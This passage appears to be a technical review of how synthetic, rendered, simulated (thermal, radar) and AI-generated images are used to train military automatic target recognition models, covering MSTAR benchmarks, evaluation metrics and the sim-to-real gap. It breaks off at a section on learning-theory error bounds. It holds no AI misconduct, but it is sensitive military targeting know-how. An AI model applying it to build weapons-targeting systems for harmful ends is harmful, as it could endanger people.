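# Simulated and synthetic images for training military target recognition, and how well the models transfer to real sensors

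## Target recognition and the shortage of labelled combat images

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds military objects in sensor data and identifies their type, such as tank, truck, howitzer or mine. Engineers used to write the recognition rules by hand or match each new image against a stock of templates. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from example images labelled with the correct answers. Armed forces have few such images of the equipment they most want to recognise, because it belongs to other forces. Many developers therefore train on synthetic images, which are generated by computer. Models trained this way usually do worse on real images.

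### What a recognition model does

Target recognition can mean classification or detection. In classification, the model receives a small image of one object and picks its type from a fixed list. In detection, it receives a whole scene containing any number of vehicles, or none, and has to draw a box around each one and give it a type and a confidence score. Detection is harder because most of any scene contains nothing of interest, and background objects such as bushes can cause false alarms. Scores on the two tasks are not comparable. Much of the radar research deals only with classification, using images already cropped around the vehicle, while work with drone cameras mostly deals with detection.

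The model learns the same way in both cases. A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it an image, compares its output with the human label, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For classification the label is a type name, and for detection someone also has to mark where each object is. The program repeats this process many times over the whole training set. Developers then test the network on images they kept out of training. The network can rely on features a human would not choose. If every training image of a tank has snow in it, the network can learn to identify tanks by the snow. A cue that predicts the label in the training images but not in real use is called a shortcut.

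### What the sensors record

Visible-light cameras record reflected light. They are cheap, small and familiar, but they do not work in the dark. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they work at night, and a warm engine deck stands out against cold ground. In a thermal image, the same tank looks different after an hour's driving than after a night under a net.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft, drone or satellite and combines many echoes into one image. The image looks little like a photograph. Metal corners and flat plates facing the radar return strong echoes and appear as bright points, surfaces that deflect the pulse stay dark, and the vehicle casts a radar shadow behind it. When the vehicle turns by a few degrees, some bright points move and others disappear. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic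 Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares sensors and finds radar attractive because it has long range and works in darkness and most weather. However, radar costs more, takes up more room and reveals its own position by transmitting.

Light and radio waves travel poorly under water, so navies look for mines with sonar, which builds images from sound echoes. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes collected along the vessel's track, much as synthetic aperture radar does.

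### Accuracy, precision, recall and mAP

Suppose a classifier sorts 200 test images into tanks and trucks, with these invented results:

| True type | Model's answer: tank | Model's answer: truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truck | 15 | 135 | 150 |

This is a confusion table (or confusion matrix). Accuracy is the share of all images that the model labels correctly, here (40 + 135) / 200, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of the model's alerts that are correct. The model raised 55 tank alerts and 40 were tanks, so its precision for tanks is 73%. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, here 40 of 50 tanks, or 80%.

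These numbers depend on the mix of images as well as on the model. If the same classifier were used on a road with 1,500 trucks instead of 150, with the same error rate for each type of vehicle, it would mislabel 150 trucks as tanks, and its precision for tanks would fall to 40 out of 190, about 21%. Its accuracy would rise to almost 90%, because trucks are easier to classify and there would be more of them. A test set with equal numbers of each vehicle is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator will face.

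The table also shows which mistakes a model makes. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) report 87.9% accuracy on ten vehicle types in real radar images, but the model mistook 20.4% of the T-72 tanks for T-62s. Both are Soviet main battle tanks of similar size. Counting them as one class raises the accuracy to 92.1%, which is a fair measure if the user doesn't need to tell them apart.

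The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1, though many papers print it as a percentage. An alert counts as a hit if the model's box has the right type and overlaps the true box sufficiently. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Kiefer, Ott and Zell (2021), in *Leveraging Synthetic Data in Object Detection on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, use the common threshold of 0.5. The evaluator then ranks all alerts for one type by confidence and goes down the list. Each further alert either finds another real object, which raises recall, or is false, which lowers precision. Averaging the precision over all levels of recall gives the average precision for that type, and the mean over all types is the mAP. Because mAP combines missed objects, false alarms, wrong types and badly placed boxes into one number, two detectors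 with the same mAP can fail in different ways.

### Why labelled images are scarce

Labelled combat images are scarce partly because of secrecy. Owners of military imagery restrict access to it, and adversaries keep their newest equipment out of sight. Ukraine, whose forces have filmed years of fighting from drones, is the main exception. But even images that a force already holds may be useless for training, because nobody has labelled them or because the people who need them cannot get access. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a survey of the US Department of Defense in which only 13% of active-duty personnel and 32% of civilian staff said that their agency had the systems to label data effectively. Respondents also named data locked up in separate departments and limited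 bandwidth among the common obstacles. Simulators offer a way around these organisational failures, since a program that places a tank in a scene can label its position automatically.

Collecting proper images is also expensive, and few laboratories can arrange the real vehicles, the site and the repeated flights it requires. In the early summer of 2001 Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, spread 17 military vehicles over 160 acres of New Mexico and spent a month imaging them by radar. US forces had captured many of the vehicles in operations such as the Gulf War, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia uses sophisticated synthetic aperture radar to collect information about military vehicles* (2001).

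Building a large labelled radar dataset takes a lot of work even when it includes no captured armour. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese dataset of 194,324 radar images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, that took nearly two years to make. A contractor flew a drone in polygons around the parked vehicles, mostly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., and drew the labels with the help of ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle stood. Labelling radar images takes specialist skill even with these aids, and no such location records are available for enemy vehicles.

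A collection of labelled images also goes out of date. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024), in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, written at the Dutch research institute TNO, point out that the shortage affects well-known vehicles as well as new ones. When an army repaints, upgrades or camouflages a vehicle, or sends it to a landscape where nobody has photographed it, the old images no longer represent it well. Kiefer and colleagues add that flight permits, privacy law and security approval for sensitive sites limit the collection of drone images. They also note that a drone can view an object from almost any height and angle, so a model has to learn many more views.

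That multiplication is the most serious of the problems, and radar is the clearest example. Camus and colleagues simulate training images of each vehicle at every half degree of a full turn, which gives 720 views at each of three depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down, measured from the horizontal). That makes 2,160 images of one vehicle in one state on one kind of ground.

Changes to the vehicle and the ground multiply the number of images needed, even under modest, illustrative assumptions. Twelve turret positions, one every 30 degrees, bring the total to 25,920. Having hatches open or shut doubles it, and having external fuel drums fitted or removed doubles it again, to 103,680. Four kinds of ground, such as grass, sand, bare soil and snow, raise it to 414,720 images for a single vehicle type. Ten types need over four million, more than twenty times the number that took Liu's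 group nearly two years. This count leaves out other radars, partial cover behind trees or walls, and every depression angle below 16 degrees or above 18.

A training set does not need every one of those combinations, because a network can fill in between neighbouring views to some extent. How far it can do this is uncertain, and radar images change quickly with angle. Real campaigns leave many combinations out. Because flying is expensive, Liu and colleagues sampled the viewing direction every 5 degrees in their city scene but only every 30 degrees in the other four, and they put only 11 of their 40 vehicle types in woodland and on bare soil. Camus's group calls it infeasible to measure all the variation and regards simulation as the only workable alternative. Each additional simulated image takes only computing time.

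### MSTAR, the standard test

Researchers who train models on simulated radar images of military vehicles nearly always test them on the same set of real images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced it in the 1990s. An aircraft carrying an X-band radar (a wavelength of about three centimetres) imaged parked vehicles from all sides at a resolution of about one foot, so a tank hull is roughly two dozen resolution cells long. In the standard test, models train on images of ten vehicle types taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. The counts below are from Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, added up by type.

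| Type | Description | Training images (17°) | Test images (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | Self-propelled howitzer | 299 | 274 |
| BMP-2 | Infantry fighting vehicle | 698 | 587 |
| BRDM-2 | Scout car | 298 | 274 |
| BTR-60 | Armoured personnel carrier | 256 | 195 |
| BTR-70 | Armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | Bulldozer | 299 | 274 |
| T-62 | Main battle tank | 299 | 273 |
| T-72 | Main battle tank | 691 | 582 |
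| ZIL-131 | Truck | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU-23-4 | Self-propelled anti-aircraft gun | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 3,671 | 3,203 |

The BMP-2 and the T-72 have more images because the set includes three individual vehicles of each, which differ in equipment such as side skirts. It includes only one vehicle of every other type. In the full standard test, the training and test images show the same individual vehicles from angles two degrees apart.

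Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, set out the ways in which a vehicle in real use may differ from its reference images: the angle of view, a turned turret, another configuration or variant, or partial concealment. Researchers use parts of the public MSTAR set to test recognition under these harder conditions, for example with three of the vehicle types at 30 and 45 degrees. Keydel, Lee and Moore also observed that a recogniser built on measured examples can handle only the situations in its database. The MSTAR programme set out to advance the rival approach, which uses a model to predict how a vehicle will look to the radar in a given situation. The case for computed images is thus older than the deep networks now trained on them.

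MSTAR became the benchmark because it was public, showed military vehicles from many angles in fairly balanced numbers, and kept the full radar signal, including the phase of the echoes, where many later sets offer only brightness. Once enough papers had used it, new methods had to be tested on it too, for comparison. By Liu and colleagues' count, more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on it, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still calls it a key benchmark after three decades. Its 14,557 images make it small by present standards. A purely simulated vehicle set from 2017, listed in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), already had 21,168.

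MSTAR is an easy test. The vehicles are centred in the image on open ground, mostly at one site, and good models trained on the real images now score about 99%. Part of that score comes from the ground around the vehicle, which differs between vehicle types and so helps a model tell them apart. Published scores are also hard to compare, because researchers have devised many versions of the test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the harder ones. A model trained on simulated images that scores poorly on MSTAR is unlikely to do better in woodland or with unfamiliar radars, but a good score shows only that the model can recognise centred vehicles on grass.

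### The sim-to-real gap

The term "sim-to-real gap" refers both to the performance that a model trained on synthetic images loses on real ones, and to the differences between the images that cause this loss. The loss is easy to measure when enough real images exist. A developer trains one model on real images and another on synthetic images, then compares their scores on the same real test set. Without real training images, which is the situation that makes synthetic data attractive, the developer has no real-trained model for comparison and can only estimate the gap from results for other vehicles.

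The differences between the images fall into three parts, in the terms that Kiefer and colleagues use for drone cameras:

- The appearance gap is a difference in how things look, such as paint that is too clean or radar echoes that are too regular. Simulators compute images from simplified physics, and the simplifications leave traces.
- The content gap is a difference in what the scenes contain and how it is laid out. A simulated road with tanks and no tractors leaves the model unprepared for tractors.
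- The third part, which they call the meta gap, is a difference in imaging conditions: altitude, viewing angle, time of day.

Differences in imaging conditions between simulated and real images are the easiest to fix, because a drone records its height and camera angle and a simulator can copy them. Differences in appearance are harder to fix and hard to judge by eye. Camus and colleagues found their simulated radar images hard to tell from the real ones in the MSTAR dataset once they removed the captions, yet the echoes from the vehicles still differed noticeably.

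Heslinga and colleagues divide the remedies into fidelity and variation. Fidelity is how closely simulated data match real measurements, and variation is how many properties of the simulated scene a developer varies, and how widely. A simple simulation that gets the relevant behaviour right can have higher fidelity than a detailed one that does not.

Some of the loss comes from dataset shift, which also affects models trained on real images. Dataset shift is a difference between the training domain (the conditions the training images come from) and the deployment domain (the conditions the model is used in). Liu's group found that established methods which had done well on earlier radar sets broke down on the new one when the viewing angle or the scene changed between training and test, even though all the images were real. A simulation-trained model that fails in a new landscape may be failing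 for the same reason, so a fair experiment has to separate the effect of simulated images from the effect of changed conditions.

Anyone fielding such a model needs to know how much of its performance carries over to real sensors, including sensors and terrain its developers did not anticipate. They also need to know which errors it makes, because a model can lose only a few points of mAP overall and still miss one type of vehicle almost every time, or label tractors as targets.

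## How synthetic target images are made and what each method leaves out

Some programs compute simulated images from a 3D model of the object and a model of the scene and sensor. Generated images come from generative models, which learn from large numbers of example images and can produce new images, or alter existing ones, without a 3D model. Developers also combine the two methods, or paste simulated vehicles into real backgrounds. All of these methods simplify something, and the choice of method largely determines how the training images will differ from what a real sensor records.

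### Rendering with 3D software and games

A renderer represents a vehicle as a mesh, a surface built from thousands of small flat facets. A developer covers the mesh with textures (images of paint, rust or mud), places it in a scene with a background and light sources, and points a virtual camera at it. The renderer then calculates the colour of each pixel from the way light travels between the light sources, the surfaces and the camera. Blender, a free 3D program, can follow many light paths per pixel and may take seconds or minutes per image. Game engines such as Unreal Engine have to draw dozens of images a second, so they replace part of that calculation with faster approximations.

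*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO, 2026) used a Blender pipeline that places 3D models of 15 military vehicle types in panoramic photographs of real places. The panoramas record the full range of brightness in every direction, so they supply the lighting as well as the backdrop. The pipeline varies the viewpoint, the distance, and the vehicle's rotation, textures and configuration.

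Many developers vary these properties far more widely than realism requires, hoping that real conditions will fall somewhere inside the range. This is called domain randomization. *A New Benchmark* (2023) gives the ranges for a Blender pipeline for general object recognition. The camera is placed at a random point on a sphere around the object, between 0.8 and 2.4 units away, and the lamp is 1 to 7 units away at an elevation of 15 to 70 degrees. Textures and backgrounds come from libraries of real images. Any such range leaves out some conditions. In this one, the lamp is never below 15 degrees, so the images lack the long shadows of early morning.

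*Objects of violence* (2020) describes an Unreal pipeline that makes images for training a model to find a type of tear-gas grenade in human-rights investigations. The pipeline varies the canister's branding, dirt, scratches and dents, and the camera's exposure, focal length and depth of field, then adds film grain and darkened corners. A parallel pipeline in the Unity game engine renders at lower fidelity but adds irrelevant "distractor" objects to the scene so that the model learns to ignore them.

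A commercial game saves much of this work because its makers have already built the terrain, vehicles and weather. For *Small Target Detection for Search and Rescue Operations using Distributed Deep Learning* (2019), Yun, Nguyen and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote a script for the military game ARMA 3 that places people and vehicles at random on a chosen map and captures them from several angles. Each image took at most 20 seconds. The group wanted to find people in the water who covered only 5 to 50 pixels, and blurred the rendered images slightly. A developer who uses a game is limited to its vehicles and level of detail.

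All of these programs can take the labels from the scene file, which contains the position of every object. The simplest method projects the mesh into the image and draws a box around it, including any parts that a wall hides. A more exact method follows a ray from each pixel to the first surface it meets and records which object that surface belongs to. *Domain Randomization for Scene-Specific Car Detection and Pose Estimation* (2018) describes using Unreal's ray tracing to get pixel-accurate labels. It also describes removing the cars from one surveillance camera's image and using the result to texture a rough, box-shaped 3D model of the same view.

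Rendered images leave out anything that nobody modelled. A mesh bought online usually shows a clean vehicle in its factory state, without improvised armour, branches, stowed kit or battle damage. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are less varied. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap in Game Engine* (Pasios, 2026) reports that images from newer engines still look different from real ones, most obviously on objects with few facets, such as wheels that are visibly polygons. An ideal virtual camera also produces none of the noise, motion blur or video compression of a drone's radio link, so developers have to add those afterwards.

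### Thermal simulation

To draw a vehicle as a thermal camera records it, a simulator first has to find the temperature of every part. Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis*, write the heat balance of a surface as:

C · ρ · h · dT/dt = Q_internal + Q_sun + Q_surroundings + Q_air

The left side is the rate at which the material stores heat, which is the product of its specific heat C, its density ρ, the depth of heat penetration h and the rate at which the temperature T changes. The right side adds the heat arriving from inside (from the engine, for example), from sunlight and from the surroundings, and the heat exchanged with moving air, which is often a loss. Thin parts warm faster than thick ones. If a surface gains a net 500 watts per square metre after sunrise, steel armour 20 millimetres thick warms by about 0.4 degrees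 a minute at first, while a 2-millimetre steel mudguard warms by about 4 degrees a minute. The two parts therefore contrast in a thermal image even if they have the same paint.

The next step converts temperature into radiation with Planck's law. In the waveband from λ₁ to λ₂ the surface emits:

L(T) = ∫ ε(λ) · (c₁ / λ⁵) · 1 / (exp(c₂ / λT) − 1) dλ

Here c₁ and c₂ are physical constants and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of the ideal radiation that a real surface gives off at each wavelength. At 300 kelvin (27°C), a rise of one degree increases emission by about 1.6% at 10 micrometres and about 4% at 4 micrometres. A vehicle therefore looks different in long-wave (8 to 14 micrometres) and mid-wave (3 to 5 micrometres) images, and images simulated for one band do not suit the other. Some researchers estimate temperatures from a real image in one band and recompute the image for another,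 but Upadhyay and colleagues call this conversion extremely difficult because emissivity also changes with wavelength.

Air weakens the radiation on its way to the camera. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some wavelengths much more than others, and most simulators calculate the loss with MODTRAN, a program from the US Air Force and the company Spectral Sciences. A few skip this step by assuming a waveband in which air is perfectly clear, an assumption Upadhyay and colleagues reject as impractical. The last step is to model the detector, and the simplest model makes its output voltage proportional to the radiation received. Real detectors respond unevenly from pixel to pixel and have dead pixels and a fixed noise pattern. Their electronics also stretch the contrast automatically and convert 16-bit measurements to 8-bit images, and this conversion can noticeably change how well an object-detection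 model performs.

Specialised tools carry out the whole chain. Rochester Institute of Technology developed DIRSIG for remote sensing, and Britain's former Defence Evaluation and Research Agency built CAMEO-SIM with an engineering firm to assess camouflage. Many such tools are proprietary and expensive. MuSES, from the US company ThermoAnalytics, is a commercial example. The company's *Physics-Based Target Models for High-Fidelity EO/IR Signature Simulation* lists heat from engines and transmissions, the delay with which thick parts warm and cool, sunlight, and heat re-radiated from the terrain. Its *Training Automated Target Recognition Systems with Physics-Based Signature Data* advertises automated production of millions of labelled images, but this is a vendor's claim about quantity and doesn't establish how well models trained on the images work.

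Even a complete simulator needs inputs that developers seldom have for a foreign vehicle: the heat output of the engine, the emissivity of the paint, and how long the crew has been driving. Developers have to guess these values or vary them across the images.

Other methods don't simulate the physics. *A System for the Generation of Synthetic Wide Area Aerial Surveillance Imagery* (2018) describes how to get thermal-looking images from an ordinary renderer by coding temperatures as colours. The renderer draws a tank in shades of magenta, each standing for a temperature, and a program then turns the colours into brightness and adds sensor noise.

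Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) use a version of this shortcut in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*. They used a generative model to make backgrounds that look like thermal images, then discarded those with implausible heat patterns or patches that looked like ordinary photographs, leaving 1,362. In Blender, they placed glowing 3D drones in front of these backgrounds and added noise and blur, producing 20,000 images with 29,945 drones. They set each drone's brightness at random, without regard to the temperature of its motors or battery, and adjusted it to keep the drone distinct from dark backgrounds. This adjustment probably leaves out many of the hardest cases, since weak contrast between drone and background is one of the main difficulties of the task. They acknowledge that the pipeline is not a full thermal simulator.

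### Radar simulation

The exact way to simulate a radar echo is to solve Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, for the whole vehicle. Programs that do this, called full-wave solvers, divide the vehicle or the space around it into small cells, with ten per wavelength as a common rule of thumb. At a wavelength of three centimetres the cells are three millimetres wide, so a box the size of a tank, 7 by 3.5 by 2.5 metres, holds more than two billion of them. A solver that follows the wave through time has to update every cell thousands of times for each viewing direction, and a training set needs thousands of viewing directions for each vehicle.

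Exact solvers are slow, and their accuracy is often wasted. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that developers rarely have a 3D model that matches the real vehicle closely enough to benefit from it. At a radar wavelength of 30 millimetres, for example, a panel that sits 7.5 millimetres further back than in the 3D model adds 15 millimetres to the pulse's round trip. This is half a wavelength, so the panel's echo cancels a neighbouring echo that it should have reinforced.

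Fast simulators rely on two approximations that work when surfaces are large compared with the wavelength. Geometrical optics treats the radar wave as rays that bounce off each facet like light off a mirror. Physical optics calculates the field that the last facet sends back to the radar, as if that facet were part of a large flat surface. Together they reproduce most of the strong echoes from a vehicle, but they do badly with edges, thin wires and fittings only a few centimetres across, such as aerials and handles.

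The French company Scalian DS has built two simulators on these approximations, and they search for echoes in opposite ways. Salsa, the newer one, uses ray tracing, sending a dense grid of rays at the 3D model. Camus and colleagues used one ray per square millimetre, so a vehicle that presents 20 square metres to the radar takes 20 million rays. The program follows each ray through up to five bounces. At the last facet it computes the strength and phase of the returning wave, taking into account the material and the polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates). It then adds up all the returning rays. The program needs no definition of a corner, because rays that enter one come back in step with each other and add up to a bright point. Ray tracing can miss a small part if no ray hits it, so the density of rays matters.

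MOCEM, which Scalian DS has developed for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years, searches the mesh for known shapes. It looks for the standard features that dominate the radar image of a vehicle:

- plates, which reflect strongly when they face the radar
- dihedrals, pairs of surfaces at right angles, such as a hull side and the ground
- trihedrals, inside corners of three surfaces, which send the pulse back towards the radar from a wide range of directions
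- rough surfaces, which scatter weakly in all directions

To find them, MOCEM projects the facets onto one another geometrically, so it does not miss small elements that would fall between rays. It then discards combinations that do not fit a standard shape, for example because their angles are too far from 90 degrees, and uses a formula to calculate the echo from each remaining shape. This produces a list of thousands of reflecting elements for one viewing direction, each with a position, a size and a direction in which it reflects. Developers can randomise individual elements in the list, which is harder to do with a finished image.

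The two programs omit different things. MOCEM ignores reflections that match no standard shape and by default follows at most three bounces. Salsa accepts any shape and follows more bounces, but it does not model edge diffraction or wires. MOCEM can model both, but Camus and colleagues turned those models off for mass production, partly because some need detailed knowledge of the real vehicle. When they compared simulated images of a BMP-2 with a real image, MOCEM was closer in some areas of the vehicle and Salsa in others. They then trained models on images from both programs.

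The methods differ far more in computing time than in accuracy. In the 2026 tests, Salsa produced 21,600 images of the ten MSTAR vehicle types in under ten minutes on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. MOCEM runs on ordinary processors and takes a few minutes per image, although a desktop processor can work on about 32 images at once. At three minutes each, the same set would take roughly 34 hours.

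To save time, both simulators have a fast mode that calculates the echoes only once, for the middle of the flight path. A real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along that path, and its viewing direction turns by about three degrees for a resolution of one foot at this wavelength. The fast mode therefore misses effects that develop during the flight, such as a shadow that shifts gradually or a reflection that flashes during part of the recording. It also leaves out the blurring caused by faulty focusing.

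The direct output is what Camus's group calls a source image, an ideal, noise-free radar image in which each echo is a perfect point. Software then makes it realistic by applying the sensor's transfer function, which describes how the radar spreads a single point. Each point becomes a blob as wide as the radar's resolution, with fainter side lobes around it. Because the source image keeps the phase of each echo, neighbouring echoes reinforce or cancel each other where their blobs overlap. The software also adds clutter, which is the grainy return from the ground, and thermal noise from the receiver.

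This separation lets one source image yield any number of radar images for training. ADASCA, the group's training software, draws a new resolution, noise level, clutter pattern and vehicle position each time it uses the image. The 2025 version also deletes some of the brightest points at random, which prevents the network from depending on any single one. Clutter made this way can match the strength and graininess of real ground but contains no tracks, ditches or bushes.

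The interaction between vehicle and ground is harder to simulate. Part of the echo bounces from the hull to the ground and back to the radar, and its strength depends on the roughness and composition of the soil. If the simulated ground is perfectly smooth, this part of the echo is too regular and too strong in certain directions. Camus and colleagues added rough ground surfaces to Salsa and generated 30 versions of every image with different ground, for a total of 648,000 images, in less than four hours. A mismatch between simulated and real ground lowers the trained model's accuracy by several points.

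The 3D model is probably the largest simplification. The group deliberately used one model per vehicle type from the internet and gave its surfaces generic materials, as a force would have to do with a vehicle it cannot measure. Turret direction, fuel drums and paint may differ from those of the vehicles in the real test images. The simulations in SAMPLE, a public set that pairs real radar images with simulated ones of the same vehicles, were instead matched to the imaged vehicles using detailed records. Results on SAMPLE therefore reflect far more favourable conditions than a user is likely to have.

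### Inserting simulated objects into real backgrounds

Real images of empty landscape are fairly easy to get, and a detector needs many of them to learn what to ignore. Developers can therefore take the background from a real sensor and simulate only the vehicle. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, did so with large MSTAR scenes that contain no military vehicles. For every vehicle and viewing angle, MOCEM produced the vehicle's echo and a mask of its radar shadow. During training, a program chose a background and one to three vehicles and merged them as follows:

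1. It cut the shadow area out of the background.
2. It filled the hole with receiver noise and applied the transfer function, so that the surrounding ground blurred into the edge of the shadow as it does in a real image.
3. It pasted the finished shadow into the original background.
4. It applied the transfer function to the vehicle's echo and added it.
5. It compressed the brightness range into an ordinary 8-bit image.

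The program computes the bounding boxes from the position of each echo. It places vehicles anywhere, including on top of buildings and forest. The group kept these impossible placements because it expected them to make the network more robust, but a model trained this way cannot learn that real vehicles keep to roads, tree lines and field edges. Each inserted vehicle also brings its simulated ground with it, so the reflections between hull and soil do not match the surrounding field, and trees in the background never partly hide it.

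Pasting can leave traces that a detector learns to recognize instead of the vehicle. To test for this, the group built scenes without pasted vehicles by joining real vehicle images with their original ground. It also inserted simulated trees and houses to see whether the detectors would react to anything pasted. The group concluded that its detectors did not depend on such traces.

Insertion also works for camera images, where the developer has to match the target's lighting direction, shadows, sharpness and noise to the background. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a thermal version in which a Chinese group stitched small real infrared images into a panorama and flew a simulated aircraft through it, with separate models for the exhaust nozzle, flame and skin. The background is real, but it comes from only one sensor, season and time of day. The renderer does not detect the mismatch when,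 for example, a simulated vehicle warmed by midday sun is placed in a panorama taken at dawn.

### Generative models

Most of the images come from two kinds of generative model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks trained against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves until the discriminator often fails. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges, usually guided by a text prompt. It learns to do this by training on real images with added noise.

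General diffusion models are trained on few military scenes, so they can generate a plausible armoured vehicle but do not reliably produce a particular type. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore adapted FLUX.1, a widely used diffusion model, to each of their 15 types with only 8 or 24 photographs per type. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original network unchanged. One language model captioned the photographs and another wrote new scene descriptions, from which the adapted models generated 150 images per type.

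Such an image has no scene file recording the vehicle's position, so a separate detection model drew the box from the prompt "military vehicle". The type label came from the adapted model that had produced the image. Both labels can be wrong. If the Boxer model draws a vehicle with the wrong number of wheels or another vehicle's turret, the image is still labelled Boxer. The procedure also keeps only one box per image. One Boxer prompt mentioned dust from a passing support truck; if the truck appears, it stays unlabelled and the detector learns to treat a military truck as background. The group judged the boxes well aligned by eye, but it reports no count of wrong shapes or missed second vehicles.

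The model can get shapes wrong because it has learned which pixel patterns tend to occur together and contains no 3D model of the vehicle. Eight photographs leave most sides of the vehicle unseen, so the network has to fill them in from other vehicles in its training data. Text prompts also give only weak control over the image. The same Boxer prompt specified a front three-quarter view with the vehicle partly hidden behind boulders, but the output did not reliably show either. Across many images, the model defaulted to frontal or slightly angled views, which are probably common in web photographs and rare in drone images.

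To control the viewpoint, the group rendered 3D vehicle models in Blender, extracted their outlines, and used an add-on called ControlNet to make the diffusion model follow them. The vehicle then appeared at the intended angle, and the bounding box from the simulation still fitted. But the method again requires 3D models, and because the outlines covered only the vehicle, the vehicle's sharpness sometimes did not match the background's. The group expects such flaws to matter more for small and distant vehicles than for the close-up photographs in its test set. The experiments that mix the generated images with real photographs test whether they improve detection.

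Inpainting changes only part of an image. A developer marks an area in a real drone photograph, and a diffusion model draws a vehicle there that fits the light and ground around it. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe the use of inpainting to add examples of vehicle types that are rare in a drone dataset. The marked area can serve as the bounding-box label, but the box is too loose if the vehicle fills only half of it. The vehicle's type is also as uncertain as in a fully generated image.

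Translation changes the style of a simulated image to look more like a real one. The simulator's boxes remain valid only if every object keeps its position and shape. Pasios compared two translation models on game images. REGEN, a GAN-type model trained to make game images look like real driving footage, kept the layout but did not improve crude objects. FLUX.2 Klein, a diffusion model, rebuilt surfaces and shapes more thoroughly, but models of this kind often invent or distort objects. He scored how close each set of images came to real street scenes, with lower scores meaning closer. REGEN did better than FLUX.2 Klein in three of four comparisons, and using both in sequence did best in all four. For images that copy the scenes of a real driving dataset, the score fell from 3.73 to 1.78.

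Pasios checked whether the labels still matched the translated images by running an existing detector on drone-view images from the game Grand Theft Auto V. The detector's mAP was 48.2% on the original images and 47.7% or 49.1% on the translated ones, so cars had not moved or vanished in large numbers. The check covers five broad classes and would not reveal a change that turned one type of tank into another. He also did not train a detector on the images, so his results don't show whether their more realistic look makes them more useful for training.

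In radar, the refinement models used for translation must be trained on real images, which are already scarce. The Camus group found earlier that a GAN could not refine vehicle types that were missing from its training data, so the method is of little use for an enemy vehicle with no real images.

Translating colour photographs into thermal images leaves out something more basic, because a photograph does not record temperature. A truck that has just parked and an identical one that has been cold since the previous day look the same in a photograph but different in a thermal image, so the network can only produce a typical case. Upadhyay and colleagues report the criticism that GANs spread thermal contrast evenly over the whole object and so lose hot spots such as the engine. Some researchers address this by giving the network a map of the hot zones, and others by building emission, reflection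 and the atmosphere into its structure. Both approaches bring back some of the physical modelling that translation was meant to avoid.

### The methods compared

| Method | Inputs needed | Cost | Typical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering (Blender, Unreal Engine, ARMA 3) | 3D models, textures, backgrounds; a game supplies most of them | Low; at most 20 seconds per image in ARMA 3 | Fine texture, field modifications and damage, camera noise and compression |
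| Thermal simulation | 3D models, material and engine data, weather, detector model | High; expensive tools and heavy computation | The vehicle's real heat history, uneven detectors, automatic contrast |
| Exact radar solver | Very precise 3D model and material data | Too high for large training sets | Little of the physics; errors come from the 3D model |
| Radar ray tracing (Salsa) | 3D model, generic materials, sensor description | Very low; 21,600 images in under 10 minutes | Edge diffraction, wires, effects along the flight path |
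| Radar shape search (MOCEM) | As for Salsa | Moderate; a few minutes per image, about 32 at once | Non-standard shapes, long chains of bounces, effects along the flight path |
| Insertion into real backgrounds | Simulated objects and real images without vehicles | Low; can run during training | Realistic placement, partial cover, interaction with the local ground |
| Fully generated images | A few photographs per type, a pretrained model | Low to moderate; one adaptation per type | Correct shape, control of viewpoint, guaranteed labels |
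| Inpainting | Real scenes, marked areas, a pretrained model | Low, plus checks of the labels | Correct type and shape, tight boxes |
| Translation to a real style | Simulated or colour images; for GANs, also real images from the intended sensor | Low per image once the model exists | Unseen vehicle types, temperature, guaranteed match with the labels |

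## Theory: when a model trained on simulated images should work on real ones

Every method of making training images leaves something out, and developers want to know in advance which omissions will reduce accuracy on real sensors. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well trained models perform on new data, partly answers this by setting an upper limit on the error. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the best-known limit, which applies to models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a tank. Telling ten vehicle types apart, or drawing boxes around them, requires more complicated versions, but the reasoning is broadly the same.

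### The error bound
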